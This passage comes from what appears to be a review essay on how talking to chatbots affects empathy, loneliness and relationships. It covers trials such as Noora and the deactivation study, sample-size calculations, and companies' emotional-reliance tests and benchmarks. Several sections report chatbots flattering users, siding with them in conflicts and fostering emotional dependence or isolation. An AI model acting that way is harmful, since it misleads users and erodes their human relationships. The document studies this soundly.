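Like these patients, an ordinary chatbot answers a curt message about as patiently as a kind one. If people learn to be considerate partly from how others react, hours of conversation with a chatbot that never takes offense could make them less considerate. Li's trial fits this idea, since students expressed much less empathy toward the chatbot Sam than toward a fellow student.

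But the trainees in Louie and colleagues' study spent 40 minutes trying to help someone, while people who open ChatGPT usually want help themselves. The trainees' last conversation was also with a machine. A man who stops comforting a chatbot because it makes no difference to the chatbot may still comfort his sister as he did before, and it would be odd to call that a loss of empathy. To find out whether people carry this habit into their relationships, researchers would have to observe them with other people after weeks of ordinary chatbot use.

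In both this trial and Kumar's, the people who only practised did not become better at expressing empathy. This counts against the idea that talking to a chatbot is good practice in itself.

### Tests with a human partner

*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) found both similarities and differences in how novice counselors communicated with the two kinds of client. A good score with a simulated person is therefore an imperfect guide to how someone will do with a real one.

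Three small studies tested how people did with a human partner. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes a program for practicing conflicts. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, tested a program called Noora. Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, describes another study of Noora, this one in a workplace. The table shows how close each test came to ordinary conversation.

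| Study | Partner in the test | Medium | Time of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (968 people) | Simulated person | Text | Within about 20 minutes |
| Louie and colleagues (94) | Simulated patient | Text | Within 75 minutes |
| *Rehearsal* (40) | Researcher playing a role | Text | Same session |
| Koegel and colleagues (30) | Specialist in autism | Video call | After about four weeks of practice |
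| Noora at work (3) | Job coaches | In person or by phone | During the weeks of practice |

In the *Rehearsal* experiment, all 40 participants watched a four-minute video about resolving conflicts and received a list of strategies. Half, chosen at random, also practiced with an opponent simulated by GPT-4 and saw how it might have responded to other replies. Everyone then had a text conversation about a new conflict with a researcher who did not know whether they had practiced. Those who had practiced appealed to shared or underlying interests twice as often (3.0 times versus 1.5) and made about twice as many proposals. They used threats and other displays of power about a third as often (1.0 versus 2.9).

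People who used the program did not do significantly better on a quiz about the strategies. So the program seems to have helped them use what the video had taught, which is more useful than remembering the names. But there were only 20 people per group, and the researcher followed rules based on the same theory, retaliating against threats and conceding after repeated cooperation. A real landlord or brother may not respond that way.

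The developers also found that a language model told only to play someone in a conflict made a poor opponent. Within a few messages it became agreeable and started to offer solutions, even if the user had offered none. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may remain difficult for longer. Still, an easy victory over an ordinary chatbot playing an angry boss may reflect the chatbot's agreeableness more than the user's skill.

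### Four weeks of practice for autistic people

The trial of the chatbot Noora is the best test of whether a skill carries over to spoken conversation. Noora presents a remark such as "My current job is too stressful", and the user labels it positive, neutral or negative and then replies by voice or text. GPT-4 grades the reply and explains the grade. If the reply lacks empathy, Noora also shows a better one that the researchers wrote in advance. Koegel and colleagues asked 15 autistic people to do this ten times a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while another 15 waited their turn. Participants were aged 11 to 35.

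Before and after the trial, each participant had a 20-minute video call with a specialist, who deliberately included at least five remarks such as having woken up with a bad headache. The share of suitable replies to these remarks rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and from 29% to 31% in the waiting group. Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen Noora user would have improved more than a randomly chosen person in the waiting group about 84% of the time.

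The specialist knew which group the person was in for only two of the 30 final calls, so biased scoring probably doesn't explain the gain. The assignment is a bigger problem, because a malfunction showed the first ten people assigned to Noora the wrong kind of remarks. The researchers removed them and recruited ten others, apparently without randomizing again. Two-thirds of the final Noora group therefore joined differently from the comparison group, which leaves the trial only partly randomized. The Noora group also started 12 points lower and so had more room to improve. Neither problem seems likely to produce a 34-point gain on its own, but the true effect could be much smaller.

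The skill was also narrow. "Bummer" counted as a suitable reply to news of a bad day, and the specialist's remarks closely resembled the ones in the program. But one participant's scores show why the video calls were useful. This person gave suitable replies to 88% of Noora's first 50 remarks, but to only 20% of the specialist's remarks before the training. After four weeks, both figures were 100%. Anyone looking only at the program's scores would have seen a small improvement in someone who hardly needed help. The participant apparently had difficulty responding without a prompt during a live conversation.

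The workplace study followed three autistic hospital interns aged 19 to 22. During the working day, job coaches made remarks, for example about a mistake or feeling overwhelmed, and noted how the interns replied. The interns started using Noora at different times, so an improvement right after each start would be hard to attribute to anything else. According to Dolan, all three improved, one of them from about 50% suitable replies to between 75% and 100%. This is the most realistic test of the five because the interns were replying to people they worked with. Its weaknesses are that it had only three participants and that the coaches presumably knew when each one had started using Noora.

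Koegel and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made friends or kept a job. They acknowledge that many autistic people are comfortable with how they communicate and see misunderstanding as mutual. For these people, a higher score for sympathetic replies may not be an improvement. Nearly all the trial's participants, however, had said they wanted to socialize better.

Most such programs have less evidence behind them. *SocialWise* (2026), a paper by the developers of another role-play program for autistic people, reports that 34 users rated the program's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5 and that all of them would recommend it. Given Kumar's findings about self-ratings, this is weak evidence of skill. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a review, calls the role of conversational agents in helping autistic people "at present speculative",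 which slightly understates the evidence for Noora but is fair to the other programs. Chatbot practice for counselors is starting to be used in real courses. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes its use by graduate students over two academic quarters. The trial compares ways of reviewing a practice session, so it is better suited to improving the program than to showing whether students treat real clients differently.

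None of these trials specifically recruited couples in conflict or socially anxious people. Both groups might be among those with the most to gain, but listening to a stranger describe a bad day is a poor substitute for the conversations they dread.

### Learning to do without the advice

The only evidence about effects on people's own relationships is self-reported. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle situations with partners, friends or family. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships, though most of this group wanted to keep using AI to get through a particular conversation or to calm down. The other half felt that AI had really helped, and they tended to use it less over time.

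Some users had cut back because they felt able to manage alone. One woman had noticed that the AI's replies always began with empathy and ended with a suggestion, and she had started talking to people the same way. Others had cut back because so much encouragement made them worry about depending on the AI. If the first reason is common, heavy use, which a company might count as success, might be a sign that a chatbot is failing to teach people anything.

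The interviews can't show how common this is. People who feel they have learned to communicate are rating their own skill, and Kumar's participants rated theirs very inaccurately. People may also use AI less because the problem has gone away. One man, who had asked AI what to do next throughout his courtship of his girlfriend, now felt that he could handle such situations himself, but he also no longer needed to win her over. His girlfriend might have a better idea of how much he has learned, but Wan and Hwang interviewed only the people who had asked for advice. Many of the 26 interviewees had turned to AI because they thought friends would always take their side, although Cheng's experiments suggest that chatbots side with users more often than human advisers do.

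## Why the studies reach different answers

An AI coach made people better at expressing empathy, an AI companion relieved loneliness for an evening, and giving up AI assistants also relieved loneliness. Most trials of ordinary conversation with AI detected no lasting change. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different people and compared different things, and most of their trials were too small or too short to detect the effects that people worry about.

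| Study | Population | Chatbot | Comparison | Duration | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 at follow-up | Companion | Heavier and lighter users | 1 year | Well-being | Slightly lower with heavier use |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults in four countries | Any, used socially | More and less frequent use | 1 year | Loneliness | Higher after more use, on one of two measures |
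| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | ChatGPT | Voice or text; type of topic | 4 weeks | Loneliness, social contact | No detectable difference |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 online workers | Companion (Jessie) | Short daily questionnaire | 1 week | Loneliness at that moment | Lower after sessions, not by the next day |
| Li and colleagues | 296 new students | Companion (Sam) | Fellow student; diary | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Lower only with a fellow student |
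| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | Companion (Replika) | Word games | 3 weeks | Loneliness, social health | No detectable difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | Steered Llama | Warm or cold version | 4 weeks | Social health | No detectable difference |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 people with a real conflict | Approving GPT-4o | Disapproving version | 1 conversation | Willingness to repair | About 0.25 SD lower |
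| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 American adults | Flattering GPT-4o | Neutral version | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social life | 0.20 SD lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users | AI assistants | Two-week or one-day break | 2 weeks | Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower after the long break |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 American adults | AI coach | Practice without feedback | 1 session | Expressed empathy | About 0.7 SD higher |
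| Koegel and colleagues | 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 | Practice program (Noora) | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Suitable replies on a video call | Up 34 points, against 2 |

### Starting, stopping, redesigning and teaching

The trials of Jessie, Sam and Replika estimate what happens when people start talking to a particular chatbot. The deactivation trial estimates what happens when people stop using AI assistants they have built habits around. Fang, Kirk, Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues mainly compared one chatbot with another, which helps a developer choose a chatbot's manner but doesn't help a user decide whether to use one. Kumar's and Koegel's trials estimate the effect of teaching delivered by a chatbot. Because of self-selection, the surveys don't cleanly estimate any of these effects.

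One woman could fit several rows of the table. Chatting with an AI companion in the evening might cheer her up without making her less lonely the next day, and a break from AI might still help her because she would phone her sister for a recipe instead of asking a chatbot.

The choice of comparison group can also hide the effect researchers are looking for. In the Replika trial, the comparison group played word games for at least ten minutes a day, the same minimum as the chatbot group. If losing ten minutes a day made people lonelier, both groups would have become lonelier and the difference between them would have been zero. Fréget and colleagues instead compared daily AI conversations with life as usual and, according to Fortune, found that the conversations left people lonelier. The results may differ partly because a comparison with word games isolates whatever is special about talking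 to a chatbot, while a comparison with life as usual also includes the effect of the time spent.

### How many people a small effect requires

A trial can detect an effect only if it stands out from the differences that chance produces. With n people in each of two equal groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n), measured in SD. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times that. The first 1.96 standard errors reach the usual threshold for significance, and another 0.84 put four out of five estimates above it. Solving for n gives

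people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect².

An effect of 0.3 SD therefore requires about 175 people per group, 0.1 SD requires 1,570, and 0.04 SD requires 9,800.

Adjusting for people's starting scores multiplies these numbers by 1 − r², where r is again the correlation between starting and final scores. In Fang and colleagues' trial, starting loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88, so an r of 0.8 seems a cautious assumption. With that r, the adjustment reduces the three numbers to about 63, 565 and 3,500.

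The next table applies this to five comparisons. The first three rows assume r = 0.8, and the other two use the precision implied by the published results.

| Comparison | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games | 0.27 SD | 18% |
| Sam or a diary | 0.24 SD | 22% |
| ChatGPT by voice or text | 0.13 SD | 57% |
| Two-week or one-day break from AI | 0.13 SD | 60% |
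| Warm or cold Llama | 0.12 SD | 63% |

If talking to a companion raised loneliness by 0.1 SD, as much as the two-week break lowered it, the Replika trial and Li's comparison of Sam with a diary would each have had about a four-in-five chance of missing the effect. The chance of both missing it is 64% (0.82 × 0.78). Their null results are therefore compatible with the deactivation trial's result, even ignoring differences in design, and equally compatible with a small benefit. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) treats Li's result as showing that AI companions don't cure loneliness. That is fair if a cure means a large improvement, but the trial can't rule out a modest one.

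The same arithmetic applies to the deactivation trial, where an estimate had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect was 0.05 SD, the trial had about a 20% chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate in the right direction would have been nearly double the true effect or more.

Allcott and colleagues detected a 0.04 SD improvement in mood in their Instagram trial, which was much larger than any chatbot trial in the table. None of the chatbot trials comes close to the size needed to detect an effect that small, which would be less than half a point on the full UCLA loneliness scale.

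### Changes that take longer than a month

How long a capacity takes to change depends on the cause. Kumar's trial showed that explicit feedback can change what people write within minutes, but losing a skill through disuse is probably much slower. Someone who discusses one quarrel a week with a chatbot instead of a friend misses four conversations with the friend in a four-week trial and about fifty in a year. A null result after four weeks is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a year's use.

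Some differences were still growing when the researchers stopped measuring. In the deactivation trial, people on the long break reported meeting more people each day than the control group, and Zhao and colleagues found that this gap widened by about 0.014 SD a day, or 0.2 SD over two weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in their sense of competence or autonomy at the end of the break, but two weeks later the long-break group scored 0.18 SD higher on both. This delayed effect could be real, or it could be due to chance or to participants having dropped out by then.

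Kirk and colleagues also found a widening gap. Each week they asked participants how much they relied on the chatbot, including whether they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. In the first week, people who discussed personal topics scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy. By the fourth week, they scored 10 points higher. The gap in willingness to disclose personal things grew from 4 points to 9. But over the same month, the warm versions lost most of their lead in how engaging people found them. A longer trial could therefore show larger effects on some outcomes and smaller ones on others, and extending a four-week trend to a year would be guesswork.

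A longer trial is more likely to be out of date by the time it is published, because companies keep replacing their models. Several of these trials used models from 2024 or earlier. If relationship-seeking kept rising at the rate Kirk and colleagues estimated, the chatbot in a paper published eighteen months after its last session would score about one and a half points lower on their ten-point relationship-seeking scale than the newest chatbots.

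Some findings go out of date faster than others. Sam's weak results might not hold for a companion with a better memory and a natural voice. The steering experiment's results should stay relevant longer because developers can still turn the trait it tested up or down. Any tendency for people to stop asking each other for help would depend mainly on how useful the assistant is, so it would probably grow as models improve.

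### People who gain and people who lose

An average effect near zero can conceal harm to some users. Suppose a chatbot makes one user in ten lonelier by 0.5 SD and the other nine less lonely by 0.05 SD. The average change is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.005 SD, which is too small for any feasible trial to detect. The scores would also become more spread out, but only by about 1%, so researchers would be unlikely to notice that either. To find the harm, they would have to know in advance what distinguishes the users who become lonelier from the rest.

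In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University and two colleagues proposed an explanation based on existing studies, not a new trial. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they argue that people with strong families and friendships tend to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult talk, while isolated people are more likely to use them as a substitute, get less practice with others and gradually lose social skill. Kraut's team called this kind of pattern "rich get richer" in their 2002 study of internet use. Zhang and colleagues also apply a safety-science model in which harm occurs when gaps in several layers of protection line up, and they consider regulation the layer most in need of repair.

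The argument makes one claim about who uses companions as a substitute and another about whom companions harm. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer confidants were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. SmarterArticles also cites a 2024 Stanford study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness. But 30 of those students volunteered that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. If they were right, some of the people at greatest risk also benefited the most, and a trial that measured average loneliness would barely detect that benefit.

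To support the second claim, a trial would have to show that a chatbot affects isolated people differently from others, and the results so far are weak and mixed. Fang and colleagues reported in March 2025 that personal conversations were associated with less social contact among participants who had socialized little to begin with. They tested many such combinations, and this one had a p-value of 0.02. Kirk and colleagues ran many tests and found no reliable differences between kinds of people, and in Ibrahim's trial flattery did not draw in people with weak social networks more than others.

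These trials had little power to detect such differences. If researchers split a trial into lonelier and less lonely halves, each estimate rests on half the people, and the difference between the two estimates carries the error of both. Its standard error is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. For 0.1 SD, that means 6,280 people per group instead of 1,570.

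Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. The 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than the non-users, and the gap was larger among people with fewer relatives and friends to rely on. It was 1.61 points on a three-question loneliness scale at the lower quartile of social connection and 0.67 at the upper quartile. Among users, however, those more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier.

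This was a single survey of volunteers, so self-selection could explain the whole result. Isolated people who learn to use a chatbot at 75 may be more resourceful than isolated people who don't, and adjusting for health and digital circumstances, as the researchers did, can't fully capture that. Lonelier people may also become more dependent. Still, the result raises a problem for the rich-get-richer argument, because people with little company have little for a chatbot to displace. They lose by using one only if they would otherwise have found company, which is more likely for a student in a new city than for a housebound widow. Both patterns could therefore hold, for people of different ages and circumstances.

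Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, looked for types of user directly. They reanalyzed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes, three-quarters of them with general-purpose assistants. Using latent profile analysis, which sorts people by their combinations of answers, they found five groups. The least attached group, 8% of the sample, treated the AI as a tool and felt no closeness to it, while the most attached, 6.5%, felt a strong bond. People with stronger bonds also found the AI more useful, so practical and social use went together. Even the most attached group, on average, did not clearly believe that the AI had feelings.

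Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in how far participants felt that the AI met their need for closeness and care, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks infer that AI can satisfy an immediate need for connection without resolving a wider lack of it. A simpler explanation is that the researchers formed the groups partly from answers about closeness to the AI. The questions about closeness and care were also about the effect of talking to the AI, so a strong association was almost guaranteed.

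The most attached group was also the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who treated the AI as a tool. One would expect the opposite if close bonds with AI left people isolated, but the most attached group contained only about 30 people, and the survey can't show what they were like before. The five groups also fall in nearly the same order on most measures, so they look more like levels on a single scale than types of people whom chatbots affect in opposite ways.

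### The missing evidence on teenagers

Null results in adults may not apply to teenagers, because adults have already learned how to handle conflict. Thao Ha of Arizona State University and colleagues made the developmental case in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* in June 2026. According to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, they argue that adolescents learn to control their emotions, settle conflicts, see other points of view and set boundaries through emotionally charged interactions with friends, partners and family.

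The team describes two ways in which chatbots could interfere. In "relational displacement", a teenager takes a problem to a chatbot and avoids a difficult conversation. One example was asking a chatbot instead of a classmate for homework help, much like the recipes in the deactivation trial. In "maladaptive relational learning", a teenager gets used to a chatbot's instant replies and constant validation and comes to expect the same from a boyfriend or girlfriend. The team also sees benefits for teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who can't get counseling. Despite its headline, the article offers a reasoned warning, supported by what students told the researchers, and doesn't measure any effect on development.

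Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short written chats about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot claimed to care and promised always to listen, while in the other it was supportive but explained that AI has no feelings. The teenagers felt closer to the caring chatbot (3.6 against 2.8 out of 5) and more often preferred it. Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the rest. This suggests that a warm manner appeals most to the teenagers most at risk according to the rich-get-richer argument, but the participants only read somebody else's chats and did not use either chatbot themselves.

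Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17. In the United States, 37% said chatbots helped them build social skills, compared with 62% in Brazil and 32% in France. Kumar's participants could barely judge their own skill after a four-minute conversation, so these figures measure confidence at best. Among American daily users, 65% found talking to a chatbot easier or more comfortable than talking to a real person, compared with 36% of less frequent users. That fits Ha's concern, but the same gap would appear if shy teenagers used chatbots more. More than half of the teenagers who asked a chatbot for personal advice had also asked a parent or a peer about the same topic, so for them the chatbot had not fully replaced advice from people.

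*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzes Reddit discussions of teenagers' relationships with AI companions and describes attachment, emotional dependence and the replacement of other people. Such accounts show that these things happen, but not how often.

The large trials offer little evidence about people under 18. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* points out that the MIT and OpenAI trial excluded them, and Kirk and colleagues also recruited only adults. The closest longitudinal evidence comes from students who are probably a little older. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports on three surveys over a short period. At both follow-ups, students who had felt more supported by chatbots at the previous survey were more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted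 later loneliness. But feeling supported at the second survey also predicted less loneliness at the third. The researchers could not get a random-intercept model to work, so their results may partly reflect lasting differences between students.

Nobody appears to have published a longitudinal or randomized study of whether ordinary chatbot use changes how well teenagers listen, apologize or settle a quarrel. The Noora trial did test a skill and included adolescents, but all its participants were autistic and the program was designed to teach that skill.

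Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will collect data from their phones. Hearing from both partners is an advance, since either can report whether the other has stopped listening. But the study leaves out teenagers who have no partner, including any who have none because they find a chatbot easier. With 300 people, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.16, twice the size of the association between use and well-being in the Character.AI follow-up. Repeated measurements should allow the study to detect smaller correlations. The study will still be observational, since teenagers choose how much to use AI.

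### A trial that could separate the explanations

The most informative trial would last a year and recruit adults who already use an AI assistant. Researchers would randomly assign each person one of three versions: one that declines personal conversations, one that has them and affirms the user, and one that has them but presents other people's points of view. They would also tell half of each group to take one question a day to a person before asking the AI. The rival explanations predict different results for this trial.

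| Explanation | Comparison that should matter | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| AI satisfies the wish for company | With or without personal conversations | Less loneliness at first, then less contact with people |
| AI replaces help from other people | With or without the daily instruction | More people to call on, then less loneliness |
| Flattery raises expectations of friends | Affirming or balanced version | Lower satisfaction, with contact unchanged |
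| Talking to AI is good practice | With or without personal conversations | Better conversations with real people |
| Self-selection | None | Heavy users lonelier in every group, but the groups alike |

The researchers would need to measure everything before the trial begins, including time with other people, which the Character.AI study first recorded at follow-up. Their questions about loneliness should specify human company. Each participant would name a friend or relative who rates the relationship separately. The pair would also discuss a real disagreement on video at the start, after six months and at the end, and raters who don't know the participant's group would score the recordings.

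Phone records should supplement self-reports. Two weeks after the deactivation trial, people in the long-break group reported using AI less than the control group did (by 0.43 SD), but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

If loneliness is about as stable over a year as well-being was in the survey by Zhang and colleagues (a coefficient of 0.75), adjusting for starting scores reduces the number of people needed per group from 1,570 to 687. A trial of three versions would then need about 2,060 people to detect differences of 0.1 SD. Detecting a difference of the same size between how lonely people and others react would take four times as many, or 8,240. If a fifth dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 10,300, which is five times the size of Kirk's month-long trial but about half that of the 2020 Facebook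 trial. Paying all groups equally should help keep dropout even.

If a third of the people assigned to have no personal conversations with the chatbot had them with another company's, the measured effect would shrink by a third and the trial would need 2.25 times as many people. Replacing the underlying model would matter less, since the researchers could give each new model the same three sets of instructions and note the date of the change.

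Researchers could hardly justify assigning a flattering AI companion to a 13-year-old, but they could offer families a setting that turns off personal conversations and randomize which schools receive the offer first. Assigning whole schools would also show what happens when a teenager's friends change their habits too, which trials of isolated individuals can't do. The trial would need a larger sample, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. With 100 pupils per school and 2% of the variation in scores lying between schools, it would need about three times as many participants (1 + 99 × 0.02) as a trial that randomized individuals.

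## What AI companies and benchmarks measure now

OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people a week, while a trial of 10,000 people would strain a university's budget. An AI company can examine its models' replies, how people use the models, and what happens in those people's lives. Companies now test replies in some detail and have published a few analyses of use, but they have published very little about their users' friendships and families.

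### Signs of emotion in three million conversations

The most detailed analysis of use accompanied the MIT and OpenAI trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name.

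The classifiers work in two stages. Five broad ones look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or issues with self-esteem. If a relevant one comes back positive, the program runs narrower ones on the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or both. Suppose a woman writes that nobody called on her birthday. The loneliness classifier should catch this, and the program then checks whether she sought support and whether the chatbot answered with endearments. If she only wants gift ideas for her sister, it stops after the first stage. Nobody at OpenAI reads the conversation, and the researchers keep only the labels. Her score on each classifier is

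share of conversations = conversations with a positive result ÷ all her conversations.

The researchers focused on people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. About 6,000 of them had most of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, most of these heavy users rarely or never had positive results. The top tenth had them regularly, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. This group would barely affect an average across all users.

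Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Most showed steady or declining signs of emotion, but a small group showed increasing signs. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the increases.

The researchers checked the classifiers against a survey of 4,076 users, although only about 400 of them had enough conversations in English to compare. The classifiers gave more positive results for users who considered ChatGPT a friend, so they do pick up something that users would recognize. One of the 11 survey questions asked how using ChatGPT had changed people's desire to interact with others. That comes close to measuring a relational outcome, but respondents had to judge for themselves what ChatGPT had changed, and the survey included only people who chose to answer a pop-up.

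A company can also draw the wrong conclusion about its own product from usage records. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers were positive three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice makes people emotional. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

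Time spent with a chatbot is also a weak indicator of a person's social life. In the trial, the correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in social contact was −0.22, so usage time accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change. This figure comes only from the 981 people who completed the study, out of 2,539 recruits.

OpenAI has since estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, show signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder. Such a low rate is hard to measure because a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users would produce about 800,000 false cases, two-thirds of the reported total. OpenAI describes its numbers as rough estimates.

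### How OpenAI tests replies for emotional reliance

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, forbids any relationship with a user that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" (OpenAI, 2025). This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can switch it off.

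The document illustrates the rule with sample replies to a user who wants to stop talking to his friends because they "never understand me anyway". An acceptable reply suggests telling his friends how he feels, while an unacceptable one agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on what he already has with the chatbot.

OpenAI's rule on emotional reliance concerns an effect on people, but its published tests check ChatGPT's replies. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test in which a language model judges whether replies break the company's policy on such reliance. The share of replies judged acceptable rose from 50.7% to 97.6% after an update in October 2025.

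The failure rate fell by 95% on a test that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to do poorly. OpenAI put the overall reduction in poor responses to people in distress at 65–80%. The two figures cover different conversations, but a larger gain is unsurprising on cases chosen for their difficulty. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI said that such tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models.

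In newer tests, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. This is more realistic, because a conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT models released that August, gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Emotional-reliance test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | 98.9% acceptable | 96.1% acceptable |
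| Difficult cases for users under 18 | 93.7% | 92.1% |

OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant. Still, the share of unacceptable replies in the simulated conversations rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, and a per-reply score can make a problem look smaller than it would to a user. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the policy, 55% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one violation (1 − 0.961²⁰), compared with 20% at a 1.1% chance. Real violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both percentages.

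A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of test. Astra also runs "dots", agents that work continuously and can follow up with people by text message or email. OpenAI tested dots for security and unauthorized actions, but the card's appendix about them includes no separate test of emotional reliance. This omission is odd because a product that contacts people first could more easily become part of their social lives than one that waits for a message.

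None of these scores measures how often bad replies occur in ordinary use. To forecast that, OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow it, has the new model rewrite the final reply, and labels the result. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used this method to predict that replies breaking OpenAI's mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. The method works well for estimating the rate of rare failures before a release. But it replaces only the last reply, so it can't show what the user would have written next or whether they would have phoned anyone afterward.

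OpenAI also checked the August models' replies during online experiments. It saw no increase in bad replies related to emotional reliance, which makes the lower test score less worrying.

### Anthropic, Google and Character.AI

Anthropic's rules have a similar aim. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give emotional support while caring whether the person has other good sources of it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is engaging. That standard is harder to test than a ban on declaring love, because a trusted person's value becomes clear over months.

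Anthropic has also analyzed use, reporting in June 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. People's messages tended to become slightly more positive during these conversations. Anthropic cautioned that it had analyzed only the language people used and could not claim lasting emotional benefits. The week-long study of Jessie showed that an emotional lift during a conversation can be gone by the next day.

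In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and researchers at Google DeepMind developed a test that counts 14 humanlike behaviors, such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal history, in a model's conversations with a simulated user. Most of these behaviors first appeared after several turns, so a test of single replies would have missed them. The team's experiment with 1,101 people supported a link between the behaviors and how humanlike people found the chatbot, but it did not test whether the behaviors affect people's friendships.

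Character.AI went further and stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. This restricted use but did not measure the effects of use. If nobody studied the change, the company missed an opportunity, because it could have surveyed users just under and just over 18 before and after. The two groups should be much alike except that the younger one lost its companions, so comparing them would have come close to a deactivation experiment on teenagers.

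### A benchmark for companionship

Outside researchers can test AI models' replies without a company's help. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used psychological theory and user data to identify 31 behaviors connected with AI companionship. They wrote 368 prompts to elicit these behaviors and labeled each model's replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral.

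If a user writes "I'm feeling a little lonely tonight", one of the Model Spec's sample messages, a chatbot that says it wishes it could hold them and calls them special would be scored as reinforcing companionship. Explaining that it is a program and suggesting they call a friend would count as maintaining a boundary. A list of films to watch would presumably count as neutral.

Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 on their benchmark and found that all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. These models are now old, though Kirk and colleagues found relationship-seeking rising from year to year. Kaffee and colleagues stress that both boundaries and emotional support matter for users' well-being. A company that only minimized companionship-reinforcing replies could end up with a chatbot that rebuffs people in distress.

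*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) extends the method to longer conversations, in which a simulated person discloses personal matters in stages. After each disclosure, three judges rate the reply as low, medium or high on ten INTIMA behaviors. The main analysis uses four of them: sycophancy, humanlike self-presentation, isolating the user from others, and trying to keep the user engaged. The final rating is the one given by at least two judges, and a language model breaks the tie if all three differ.

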